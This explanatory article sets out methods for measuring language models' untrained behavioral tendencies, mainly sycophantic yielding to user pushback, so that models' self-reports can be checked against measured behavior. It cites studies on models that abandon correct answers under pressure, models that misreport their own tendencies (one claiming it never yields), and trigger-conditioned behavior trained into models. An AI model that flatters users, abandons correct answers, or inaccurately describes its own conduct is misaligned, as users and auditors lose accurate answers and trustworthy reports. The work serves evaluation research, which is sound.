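# How to measure a language model's native dispositions as ground truth for its self-reports

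## What a native disposition is and why it has to be measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies build chat assistants on these models, and the assistants can answer questions about how they tend to behave. A self-report is a model's own statement of how it behaves or what it prefers. Collecting self-reports is much easier than observing a model over thousands of tasks, so researchers and auditors would like to know whether self-reports are true.

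A model's self-report is easy to check when it describes a tendency that researchers trained into the model. Suppose they train a model to take the gamble whenever it has to choose between a gamble and a sure payment. If the model then produces the sentence "I am risk-seeking", they can compare it with the training. The same model has other tendencies that they didn't train. For example, it may drop a correct answer and agree with a user who objects. Nobody chose or recorded how often it does so. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B, an openly released model from Meta, how often it would give way like this, and it answered 0%. To check that figure, they had to ask it questions, object to its correct answers and count how often it gave way.

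Risk-taking in this example is an instilled disposition, a tendency that experimenters deliberately trained into a model, so they know the intended value. Giving way to a user who objects is a native disposition, a behavioral tendency that the experimenters did not train into the model for the study.

### Dispositions as patterns of behavior

A disposition is a regularity in how a model behaves across tasks, so a single answer does not show one. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to limit a child's tablet use automatically. A Claude model asked which device the child had, while a GPT model gave instructions for several devices without asking. One exchange cannot show whether either model usually works that way, so Song and colleagues ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, three times each, and recorded how each run went on 23 points of conduct,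 such as when the model asks the user questions. The models' conduct was regular enough that profiles built from one part of the tasks still told the models apart when compared with profiles built from the rest.

The technical literature mostly calls dispositions "propensities". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as "systematic tendencies in model behaviour", including biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits, and contrasts them with capabilities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A model that can defend a correct answer can also abandon it, so a test of ability will not show which it usually does.

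The two also need different mathematics. Psychometricians often model the chance of success on a test item as $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the test taker's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the item, $a$ the sharpness with which the item separates strong from weak test takers, and $\sigma$ the S-shaped logistic function. On this model more ability always helps. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues let $\theta$ stand for a propensity and multiply two such curves:

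$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Here $A$ is a scaling factor, and the product is high only when $\theta$ is between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best, but an overcautious chooser would take the first and a reckless one the third.

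How strong a disposition must be to change a system's choice varies from item to item. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a system that likes red and has to pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to produce the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will do it. A mild disposition therefore shows up in the first case but not the second, which is one reason a single summary score depends heavily on the mix of situations in the test. A result such as "the model gives way 20% of the time" is hard to interpret without knowing which questions and objections the test used.

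### Training, checkpoints and sampling

A model acquires its tendencies in stages. In pretraining, a developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next piece of text well across a very large body of writing. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably act as an assistant. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses as the term for techniques applied after initial training. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, names two widespread techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's judgments about which of two answers is better, fit a scoring model to those judgments, and train the language model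 to score well. Experimenters who want to instill a disposition then fine-tune the model further, often by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. It matters which checkpoint a researcher questions, because two checkpoints of the same model can behave much alike but differ in how accurately they describe themselves. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) compares two checkpoints from a run that trained a model to choose products on behalf of fictional characters with particular tastes. The model's choices followed the intended tastes closely at both checkpoints, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.92. But the correlation between its choices and its own description of them rose from about 0.25 to 0.83, although the researchers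 had not trained it to describe itself.

Even a single checkpoint does not give a single answer. At each step the model assigns a score $z_i$ to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user of the model chooses. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a concession to the user and one that begins a defense of the answer, and the concession scores one point higher. The model concedes 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and always as the temperature approaches 0, even though its weights stay the same. The rate at which a model concedes therefore depends on the settings as well as the checkpoint, and at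 temperature 0 a moderate tendency to concede looks like a fixed habit.

### Why experiments on instilled dispositions leave the native case open

The best-known evidence that models can describe their own tendencies is *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on choices that always favored one kind of option, such as the risky one, without labeling either option as risky. Asked to describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, the model answered "Risk-seeking", as quoted in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They also trained models to write insecure code, and to play a game in which the model tries to make a person say a secret word. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reran all three experiments on open models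 with a very small adapter. Answers showed awareness of the trained behavior 100% of the time for risk, 85% for insecure code, and 66% and 56% for two secret words.

Betley and colleagues' models correctly reported their trained tendencies, even though the prompt gave no hint of them and the fine-tuning data contained only examples of the behavior. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* interprets these reports as requiring the model to have access to its own internal workings. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, leave open another explanation, that the training that produced the risk-taking may also have produced a habit of self-describing as risk-seeking. There is some hope that models can also report native dispositions if the first explanation is right, but much less if the second is, because nobody has trained a native disposition and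 its description into the model together.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a joint effect could arise. It found that fine-tuning a model on risky or safe choices amounted to adding one fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal activity. Adding such a vector, with no other change to the model, was enough to shift both its choices and its self-description. A correct report after fine-tuning therefore doesn't require a record of past behavior. The finding does not decide between the explanations, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites it as evidence for introspection.

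In models without such fine-tuning, it is easier to change choices without changing self-descriptions, and vice versa. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, added vectors to four open chat models and measured their risk-taking in a card game and a balloon game, as well as their answers to two questionnaires. Vectors built from descriptions of personality and attitudes to risk shifted the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons but shifted play in none of 40. Vectors built from the models' own choices in the games shifted play in all 16 comparisons but shifted the questionnaire answers only weakly. This second result seems to conflict with the one from Wang and colleagues. A likely reason is that Betley's training data covered many scenarios, whereas a vector from one game kept only 7% of its effect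 in the other and so probably carried little of a general notion of risk.

Breadth matters because a native disposition is seldom as uniform as "always take the risky option". A model may give in to pressure on history questions but not on arithmetic. Betley and colleagues included a conditional case, in which models take risks only when a trigger appears in the prompt, and reported that the models could tell they had such a trigger. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce that result. Their models learned the conditional behavior almost perfectly but still did poorly on questions about it.

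Training a disposition into a model also doesn't always enable the model to report it. Agarwal trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to cook without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The share of dishes for which the model left out all five rose from 4% to about 90%. Agarwal also asked the model to list ingredients that it would avoid but a traditional chef would use. Before this training, it named on average 0.48 of the five ingredients, compared with 0.16 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.07 after reinforcement learning. But how well the model seemed to know its constraint depended on the question. When Agarwal asked only which ingredients it would use, its answers predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, ten points better than a guess from each ingredient's overall rate.

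Models also seem to report a recent change more readily than something that was there all along. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an adapter to make a model describe its own learned behaviors. When two hidden behaviors were added after the adapter was trained, 22% and 26% of answers described them correctly. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the same behaviors were already in the starting model. Both behaviors were implanted and had known descriptions, so the comparison is only a stand-in for native dispositions. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested native dispositions directly by comparing questionnaire answers with human ratings of the models' open-ended replies. The average correlation was only 0.09, though it was 0.40 for verbosity.

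### Two senses of "native", and the developer's intention

Plunkett and colleagues call a preference native when their own fine-tuning has not shaped it. The word can also have a stricter meaning, a tendency that the model had before post-training began. A model's tendency to give in when a user objects, for example, might come from pretraining text in which people defer to one another, or from post-training in which human raters preferred agreeable answers. For an experimenter who studies the finished assistant, the tendency is native in both cases. It is native in the stricter sense only if the base model also shows it, and the experimenter has to compare base and post-trained checkpoints to establish that. "Native disposition" here has the broader meaning, and "already present in the base model" is a clearer phrase for the stricter one.

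On the broader meaning, some native dispositions are also what the developer wanted. Developers publish model specifications, documents that set out how a model should behave, but these can't serve as ground truth for self-reports because they record what the developer intended, and the model may behave differently. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a proposal for judging such documents under the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, includes a check on whether the system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that a company discloses are the ones in use. One suggested warning sign is a mismatch between the disclosed prompts and those that outsiders have extracted.

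Training can produce a disposition very different from the intended one. In a further experiment, Agarwal rewarded the cooking model for avoiding the five ingredients when asked what it would use itself, and for naming them when asked what a chef would use. The trained model included them almost everywhere and left out all five for only about 3% of dishes. If Agarwal had treated the intended disposition as ground truth, a correct report of "I would use butter" would have been scored as an error.

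### What a claim of accuracy asserts

Atkinson and colleagues distinguish three quantities: the target preferences $p$ that they tried to train in, the preferences $\hat{p}$ that they infer from the model's choices, and the preferences $\tilde{p}$ that the model reports. The correlation of $\hat{p}$ with $p$ measures how well the training worked, and the correlation of $\hat{p}$ with $\tilde{p}$ measures how accurate the self-reports are. So even for an instilled disposition, a careful test compares the self-report with measured behavior and uses the target to check the measurement. A native disposition has no $p$, so an error in $\hat{p}$ can't be caught by comparing it with a target.

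To show that a model accurately reports a native disposition, we therefore need its report, a measurement of what the report describes, and a closer match between the two than chance or general knowledge would produce. Song and colleagues found that self-reports matched what a model most often did on roughly half of the 23 aspects of behavior they studied. How good that result is depends on the number of options for each aspect. For example, there were four options for when a model asks the user questions, so a blind guess would be right a quarter of the time.

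General knowledge is harder to rule out than luck as an explanation for accurate self-reports. A model trained on a lot of text about AI assistants can describe a typical assistant, and the description will fit the model to the extent that the model is typical. Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions and asked them to predict their own behavior. The predictions were just as good when the models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead. Even self-reports that are more accurate than luck and general knowledge can explain would not establish introspection, a term that Atkinson and colleagues reserve for reports that are accurate and caused by the process they describe. A record of behavior can test only whether the reports are accurate.

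To build that record, researchers first choose which behavior to count and in which situations. They then draw enough samples, inferring preferences from the model's choices when counting is not enough. Next, they vary the wording and the setting, and compare base checkpoints with post-trained ones. They turn to the self-report last, when they can estimate how much of any mismatch comes from measurement error and how much of any match comes from general knowledge about AI assistants.

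## Defining the behavior to be measured

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with a user without good reason. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several kinds of sycophancy: agreeing with false claims, approving of what a user did in a personal conflict, supporting a user's political views, and not questioning how a user has framed a request for advice. A model may do one of these often and another rarely, so no single measurement can show whether the statement "I am not sycophantic" is true.

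A model's self-report becomes testable once researchers replace the trait word in it with a target quantity, the exact number they want to estimate. To define that quantity, they have to specify the event they count, the situations in which they look for it, a comparison condition, the exact model and a scoring rule. Yielding to pushback is a convenient example. A model answers a question, the user objects, and the model answers again.

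### The event and the situations

Even in this short exchange, researchers can count every changed answer, only changes from right to wrong, or only changes to the answer that the user proposed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy emerges in training, counts changes from right to wrong. It also uses two tests of other behaviors. In one, users describe their background and beliefs and ask which of two positions the model supports, and the study counts answers that agree with the user. The other presents social and moral dilemmas and counts responses that protect the user's self-image.

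Researchers who measure changes from right to wrong must still decide how many attempts make up one trial. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts a question as lost if at least one stated wrong opinion changes the model's answer. If three wrong opinions each had an independent 20% chance of changing the answer, at least one would do so 49% of the time. A model that correctly reported a 20% chance for a single wrong opinion would then not match the published rate.

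The situations include the questions and what the user says about the answers. Researchers usually group them into types, called conditions, and calculate a separate rate for each. Blandfort and Pawar, for example, measured yielding separately for each academic subject in a multiple-choice exam.

The choice of questions can change the result several-fold. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked 11 commercial models to judge whether the narrator's action in each of 240 short moral stories was wrong or acceptable. They first asked each question 21 times to see how settled a model's judgment was. When a user then stated the opposite opinion, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than without the remark. The effect was 17.5 points on stories where all 21 first answers had agreed, and 91.7 points on the ten stories where at least four of the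 21 had differed from the rest.

The overall figure is a weighted average:

$$\Delta = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\Delta_b$$

where $\Delta_b$ is the effect in group $b$ of the questions, $n_b$ is the number of questions in that group, and $N$ is the total. A test with more borderline questions gives a higher $\Delta$ for the same model. An auditor who expects users to bring mostly borderline questions would therefore need the separate group effects.

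### The comparison condition

A model may change its answer simply because someone asks again. Suppose it changes 60% of its correct answers after an objection and 45% after a neutral remark. The objection then accounts for 15 percentage points, and the rest of the 60% has other causes, such as the model being unsure from the start. A self-report should match the 60% if researchers ask the model how often it changes a correct answer after a user objects, and the 15 points if they ask how much the objection adds.

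Huang and Zhang replayed each conversation with the user's remark and again with only that remark deleted. For question $i$, let $r_i$ be the share of replays in which the model leaves its first answer. The effect of the remark is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_{i,\text{pressure}} - r_{i,\text{control}}\right)$$

The control rate to subtract can be large. In a separate set of arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time in the control, where there was no pressure. Deleting the user's remark is also a slightly different control from replacing it with a neutral one. Deletion isolates the effect of everything the remark adds, while a neutral replacement isolates the effect of the disagreement in it.

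A comparison is useful only if its two conditions differ in nothing except what researchers want to study. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that a comparison in the SycEval benchmark varied more than the timing it was meant to test. SycEval had reported that models yield more when the user objects before the model answers than when the user objects afterwards. An objection that comes first has to propose an answer, because there is nothing yet to reject. But at the two weakest of SycEval's four levels of objection, the later objection said only that the model was wrong. Gupta and colleagues added a later objection that names an answer. In five tests on small open models, naming an answer raised the share of responses that matched the user's answer by 14 to 49 percentage points. When both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three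 of the five tests.

### How two reasonable definitions rank the same models

"Yielding to pushback" does not specify whether the user proposes another answer or only questions the first one, and both are ordinary ways to object. Huang and Zhang measured both on the moral stories, and the results for four of their models show how much the choice matters. The figures are percentage points above the control.

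| Model | User states the opposite verdict | User questions the verdict without stating another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

GPT-5 mini yields far more than Haiku 4.5 by the first definition and far less by the second. This difference is not due to one odd wording. Huang and Zhang used three strengths of each kind of objection and ranked ten models under each. The average correlation was 0.82 between rankings from two stated opinions, 0.88 between rankings from two bare challenges, and −0.01 between rankings from an opinion and a challenge. Each kind of objection therefore ranks the models consistently, but the rankings from the two kinds are almost uncorrelated. They were more similar when the models had to answer yes or no instead of replying freely, so the definition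 should also specify the answer format.

Which kind of objection is more effective also varies by model. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, pushback without content produced the lowest rates of giving in for a Mistral and a Gemma model, at 10.7% and 0.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 38.6%, slightly higher than the 32.8% for a single stated opinion. If a model's self-report is only that it "rarely gives in", the choice of objection could determine whether a researcher finds it accurate.

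### The exact model

A measured rate is specific to one configuration of a model. The description of that configuration has to include the weights, any compression of them, the system prompt, the reasoning setting and the temperature. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the date of the measurement is also useful, because the developer may replace the weights.

Temperature, reasoning settings and system prompts can each change the measured result. Gupta and colleagues drew 20 responses per question at a temperature of 0.7 because a temperature of 0 can hide a moderate tendency to yield. Reasoning is harder to keep the same across models. Huang and Zhang ran nine of their models without visible reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra has no such setting, and they had to send its encrypted reasoning back to it with every replay. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues scored color preference on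 a scale from −3 for blue to +3 for red. GPT-4o scored −0.76 with no system prompt and 0.24 with one that asked it to have no systematic preference. Even an instruction to be neutral can change the behavior being measured, so a self-report collected under one system prompt may be inaccurate for behavior measured under another.

### Scoring the responses

The scoring rule determines whether a response counts as an instance of the event. The simplest rules use something a program can check. Suppose the model is a customer-service agent that has refused a refund, and the user objects. The agent can issue a refund only through a tool call, a structured request to other software, so a program can check the log to see whether it yielded. In a multiple-choice test, a program can compare the letters of the first and second answers. These rules don't require anyone to interpret the response, but they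 can miss part of the behavior, such as when the agent promises a refund without issuing it.

A test may also need instructions that affect the behavior it measures, such as telling the model to reply with only a letter so that its answers are easy to read. Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the user's objection to the original question and changed its wording slightly. On the same 36 questions, yielding to the objection rose by 19.0 points in one small model and fell by 7.8 in another.

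When responses are free text, researchers often have a second language model judge them. Suppose the judge misses a share $m$ of real changes and wrongly reports a change in a share $f$ of the other cases. If the true rate is $p$, the measured rate is

$$p_{\text{measured}} = (1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

With $m = 10\%$ and $f = 5\%$, the true rates of 60% and 45% become 56% and about 43%, and the effect of pressure shrinks from 15 points to 12.75. This assumes that the judge makes the same errors in both conditions. A judge that counts a polite phrase such as "you're right to ask" as a concession will make more errors after objections than after neutral remarks, which could produce an apparent effect where there is none. Gupta and colleagues checked their judge on 48 responses and found it agreed with the majority of four human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

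Human raters are most useful when there is no countable event and no right answer, as with flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) develops rating questions for such cases. To test the questions, researchers told a chatbot either to flatter and agree with the user or to challenge them, then showed participants the conversations and treated the instruction as the ground truth. This shows whether the scale can detect requested flattery, which may be more obvious than a model's native flattery. Human ratings also vary from person to person, and because they are expensive, researchers usually collect fewer of them, which adds sampling error. People can also serve as a baseline for models. To measure social sycophancy, *Don't Blame The Preferences* uses the same model judge to score replies written by humans and by models.

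### Why an answer key also tests knowledge

The number of answers a model changes from right to wrong depends on how much it knows. Suppose two models each drop 10% of the answers they know and all of their lucky guesses. On 100 questions with four options, the first model knows 80 answers and guesses another 5 correctly, so it will lose 13 of its 85 correct answers, or 15%. The second knows 40 and guesses 15 correctly, so it will lose 19 of 55, or 35%. The second model seems more than twice as likely to yield, though both drop known answers at the same rate.

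One way to remove many lucky guesses is to keep only the questions that a model still answers correctly after the options swap places, as *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* does. This leaves each model with its own set of questions, and the sets may differ in difficulty.

Knowledge and skill also matter after the objection, because a model can use the second turn to check its work. Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, which required a model to track two counters over many rounds, showed the difference between correcting an answer and giving in. After a stated opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 51.1 percentage points more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Under most of the polite objections, the share of its replies with visible calculations rose from 15% to at least 70%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 16.5 points more likely to change a right answer than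 a wrong one, and when it showed no calculations it changed its answer 98% of the time. A count of changed answers would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's capitulations. The moral stories have no answer key, so they avoid this problem but can't show whether a change was an improvement.

### From questionnaire statements to scenarios

Traits such as empathy have no answer key, and researchers often just ask models to fill in personality questionnaires. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned such questionnaires into behavioral tests of empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They took 260 statements from published questionnaires and kept 155, dropping those with no equivalent in giving advice, such as one about sweating when anxious.

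Taubenfeld and colleagues then reworded each statement as a tendency in giving advice. For example, "I put myself in others' shoes" is ambiguous for an adviser, who could take the viewpoint of the user or of the user's friend, so they changed it to a tendency to recommend that an upset person try to see the other side. A language model wrote 16 scenarios for each statement, in which a user must choose between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every scenario, and only the 2,262 that all three accepted were kept. To test whether the checkers were paying attention, the researchers also attached the wrong statements to 100 scenarios, which raised the rejection rate from 8% to 87%.

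Each of 25 models answered every scenario 20 times at a temperature of 1. The prompt required a recommendation of exactly one of two actions in at most two sentences, because most models otherwise tended to answer that both were possible. A judge model classified each answer by the action it recommended. Its labels matched the researchers' on all 100 answers that they checked by hand, and it left 4% of answers unclassified. The target quantity for a scenario was the share of answers that recommended the action expressing the trait.

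For each scenario, ten people from a pool of 550, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, also chose the action they preferred. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a discounted trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, while Grok 4 advised booking. Where 80% to 90% of people agreed, the larger models matched the majority's choice in roughly 80% to 85% of scenarios, and the smaller ones often did little better than chance. Where people were evenly divided, a model still gave the same recommendation in more than 90% of its repeats on average.

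To compare these leanings with self-reports, Taubenfeld and colleagues asked the models to rate their agreement with the reworded statements from 1 to 7. They used only scenarios in which fewer than 70% of people had agreed on an action. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint of 4 on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time on average. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement did not reliably predict more of the matching behavior, and for several traits the relationship was negative.

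The limit on human consensus is necessary because some scenarios leave little room for a disposition to affect the answer. A model may accurately report that it tends to recommend seeing the other person's side, and still advise against it when the other person's view is harmful. Another model may accurately report that it favors quick action when both choices are defensible. If most test scenarios involve unread contracts and purchases that the user can't afford, it will still nearly always advise caution. Its low rate of impulsive advice would reflect the choice of scenarios and wouldn't show that the self-report is wrong. Measuring whether a model yields to pushback has the same problem when the user objects with a correct proof, since any sensible model should then change its answer.

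But consensus control does not put ratings and rates on a common scale. A rating below 4 contradicts a rate above 50% only if the middle of the rating scale corresponds to an even split on these scenarios. The self-reports also fail to rank the models correctly, which is better evidence against them because it doesn't depend on that assumption. Both results apply to advice a model gives when it has to choose, but the same model might hedge in an ordinary conversation.

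### A propensity as a position on a scale

Taubenfeld and colleagues exclude scenarios in which the situation largely settles the answer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues keep such items and state, for each one, the range of tendencies that leads to the right choice. Their bi-logistic model is the product of two S-shaped curves introduced earlier, with $\theta$ for the propensity and $b_l$ and $b_u$ for the ends of that range. A plain product has a flaw: the narrower the range, the lower the peak, so even an ideally placed chooser would seem likely to fail. The full formula corrects this:

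$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\sigma(a'(\theta-b_l))\;\sigma(a'(b_u-\theta))}{\sigma(a'r)^2}, \qquad r=\frac{b_u-b_l}{2}, \qquad a'=a+e^{1/r}-1$$

Here $r$ is half the width of the range, and $a'$ makes the curve steeper when the range is narrow. The probability is exactly 1 at the midpoint and about 0.5 at each limit. In the earlier choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues place the limits for risk aversion at −3 and 1. With $a = 1$, a chooser with a risk aversion of −1 always picks the best option. The probability of picking it falls to 54% at a risk aversion of 1, 17% at 2 and 4% at 3.

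The capability curve is the special case of this model in which $b_u$ goes to infinity, so there is no upper limit and a higher $\theta$ never does harm. Two limits are necessary because an item on which the propensity makes no difference and an item that requires perfect neutrality both have a midpoint of 0, so the midpoint alone can't distinguish them.

To estimate $\theta$, a researcher needs the limits for each item and a record of successes ($y_i = 1$) and failures ($y_i = 0$). Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 assign the limits with a written rubric. They then chose the value of $\theta$ that makes the record most probable, which means maximizing

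$$\ell(\theta)=\sum_i \left[\,y_i\log p_i(\theta)+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i(\theta))\,\right]$$

where $p_i(\theta)$ is the probability from the formula above. They wrote easy items on purpose, because a failure on a hard one could come from lack of ability, a confusion that they criticize in ordinary behavior rates. The result is a position on a scale, so a researcher who wants to check a self-reported rate has to convert it first. For example, $\theta = 2$ predicts the best choice 17% of the time on the gamble above.

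They applied the method to 12 models and four propensities: preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of speaking beyond one's knowledge). Without a system prompt, the models differed most on risk aversion, with scores from −2.79 for Llama 3.2 (strongly risk-seeking) to 1.10 for a small DeepSeek model. Information about propensities slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would get right. On benchmarks that the predictor had not seen, it raised the AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, by 0.019.

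A simple rate of yielding to pushback doesn't show whether a model yields when it should. A model can fail by yielding too readily when the user is wrong or by never yielding when the user is right, and the two limits would distinguish these failures. Researchers wouldn't have to label every change of answer as sycophancy, but they would have to judge how strong each objection is.

In October 2026, Romero and colleagues released rubrics and 8,376 multiple-choice items for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power, altruism and conformity, but not sycophancy. Each item has three options and is meant to separate two neighboring levels on a scale from −3 to +3. GPT-4o wrote the items, each with an intended range, and GPT-5.1 then assigned a range without seeing the intended one. The two ranges were identical for 30.5% of the items, and both limits were within one level for 83.2%.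 Averaged over all items, the center of the assigned range was close to that of the intended range, but for universalism and benevolence the assigned range was typically more than one level away from the intended one.

An error of one level is large for native dispositions. Of the 48 values that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured without a system prompt, 42 were less than one level from neutral, so a consistent error in the limits could reverse the apparent direction of a tendency. They acknowledge that the ranges have no ground truth, and they did not estimate any model's propensity. Their battery supplies common definitions for many traits, but its value for checking self-reports depends on whether estimates based on it predict what models do.

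## Drawing enough samples of behavior

A model that backs down in response to 30% of objections might do so once, three times or not at all in five trials. Researchers can only estimate the true rate from the trials, so they need enough of them that a self-report doesn't look accurate or inaccurate by chance. The trials also need to be varied, because a thousand answers to similar questions can provide little more information than fifty.

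### Fresh conversations and temperature

Each trial should start in a new conversation. A model computes every token from all the text before it, so if a researcher asks the same question 20 times in one chat, each answer after the first depends on the earlier ones. Once the model has firmly defended an answer, it may be more likely to defend it again, and the 20 answers could provide little more information than one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that researchers who study people can't start over this way, since a person can't completely forget an earlier train of thought.

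A single answer at temperature 0 does not replace repeated trials, because it hides how strong the tendency is. Averaging such answers over many questions can also give the wrong rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with two possible answers. Suppose the model's chance of giving the first answer varies evenly from one third to 1 across the questions, so that its average is 67%. At temperature 0, the model always gives the first answer when that chance is above one half and never gives it when the chance is below one half, so the average rises to 75%.

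Lowering the temperature doesn't reliably reduce noise. Miller shows that if the chances of a given answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, a temperature of 0 removes the variation between repeats but triples the variation between questions. Wang observed a similar tradeoff on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise came from repeats, and at 0.2 most came from the choice of questions, but the total stayed about the same.

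Even at temperature 0, identical requests to a commercial model can return different answers, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Servers process requests from several users together in batches, and according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round intermediate results, that order slightly affects the sum. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such effects hardly changed token probabilities near 0 or 1 but mattered for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Repeats at temperature 0 may differ because of server traffic, so how often they differ doesn't measure how often the model concedes in ordinary use.

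When the behavior being measured depends on a single token, such as a one-letter answer, and the developer exposes token probabilities, a researcher can read the probability of each option directly instead of sampling. Miller recommends this where possible. It does not work when the model reasons before it answers, because the probability of the final letter then depends on that reasoning.

### The error of a rate and of a difference

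Suppose a researcher draws $n$ independent trials and the true rate is $p$. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

$$SE(\hat p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and for the difference between two rates from separate sets of trials it is

$$SE(\hat p_1 - \hat p_2) = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

A rate near 50% measured over 50 trials has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of 10 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

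The model in the earlier example changes 60% of its correct answers after an objection and 45% after a neutral remark. With 50 trials of each, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point effect runs from about −4 to 34 points. These data would fit both a self-report that objections make no difference and one that they add 30 points. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many trials.

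Researchers can do better by using the same questions in both conditions. Some questions produce more changed answers than others whatever the user says, and this shared variation cancels when they subtract one result from the other:

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

If the two conditions have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, so 50 paired questions are as informative as 100 separate ones per condition. Huang and Zhang's design allows pairing because it replays each conversation with and without the user's remark.

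Many tests of self-reports need a separate rate for each condition, such as each school subject, which leaves few trials per condition. With 20 trials per subject, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Errors of that size limit how well even a perfect self-report could correlate with the measured rates.

### Repeats and new situations

The formula for a single rate assumes independent trials drawn from the whole class of situations the claim covers. Researchers often write a few dozen scenarios instead and run each many times. Repeating a scenario shows how the model behaves in it, but gives no information about scenarios the researchers didn't write.

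Wang separates the two sources of error. Prediction noise comes from drawing different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from having drawn one set of questions when another would have been equally good. For $k$ situations sampled $m$ times each, the variance of the average rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{km}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the true rates between situations and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance within one. Extra repeats shrink only the second term.

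Suppose that the average rate is 0.3 and that the rates of individual situations have a standard deviation of 0.3. Then $\sigma_b^2 = 0.09$. For yes-or-no events, $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $p(1-p)$, which equals $0.3 - (0.3^2 + 0.09) = 0.12$. A researcher who can afford 1,000 samples could divide them in these ways:

| Situations | Samples of each | Between-situation term | Within-situation term | Standard error |
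|---|---|---|---|---|
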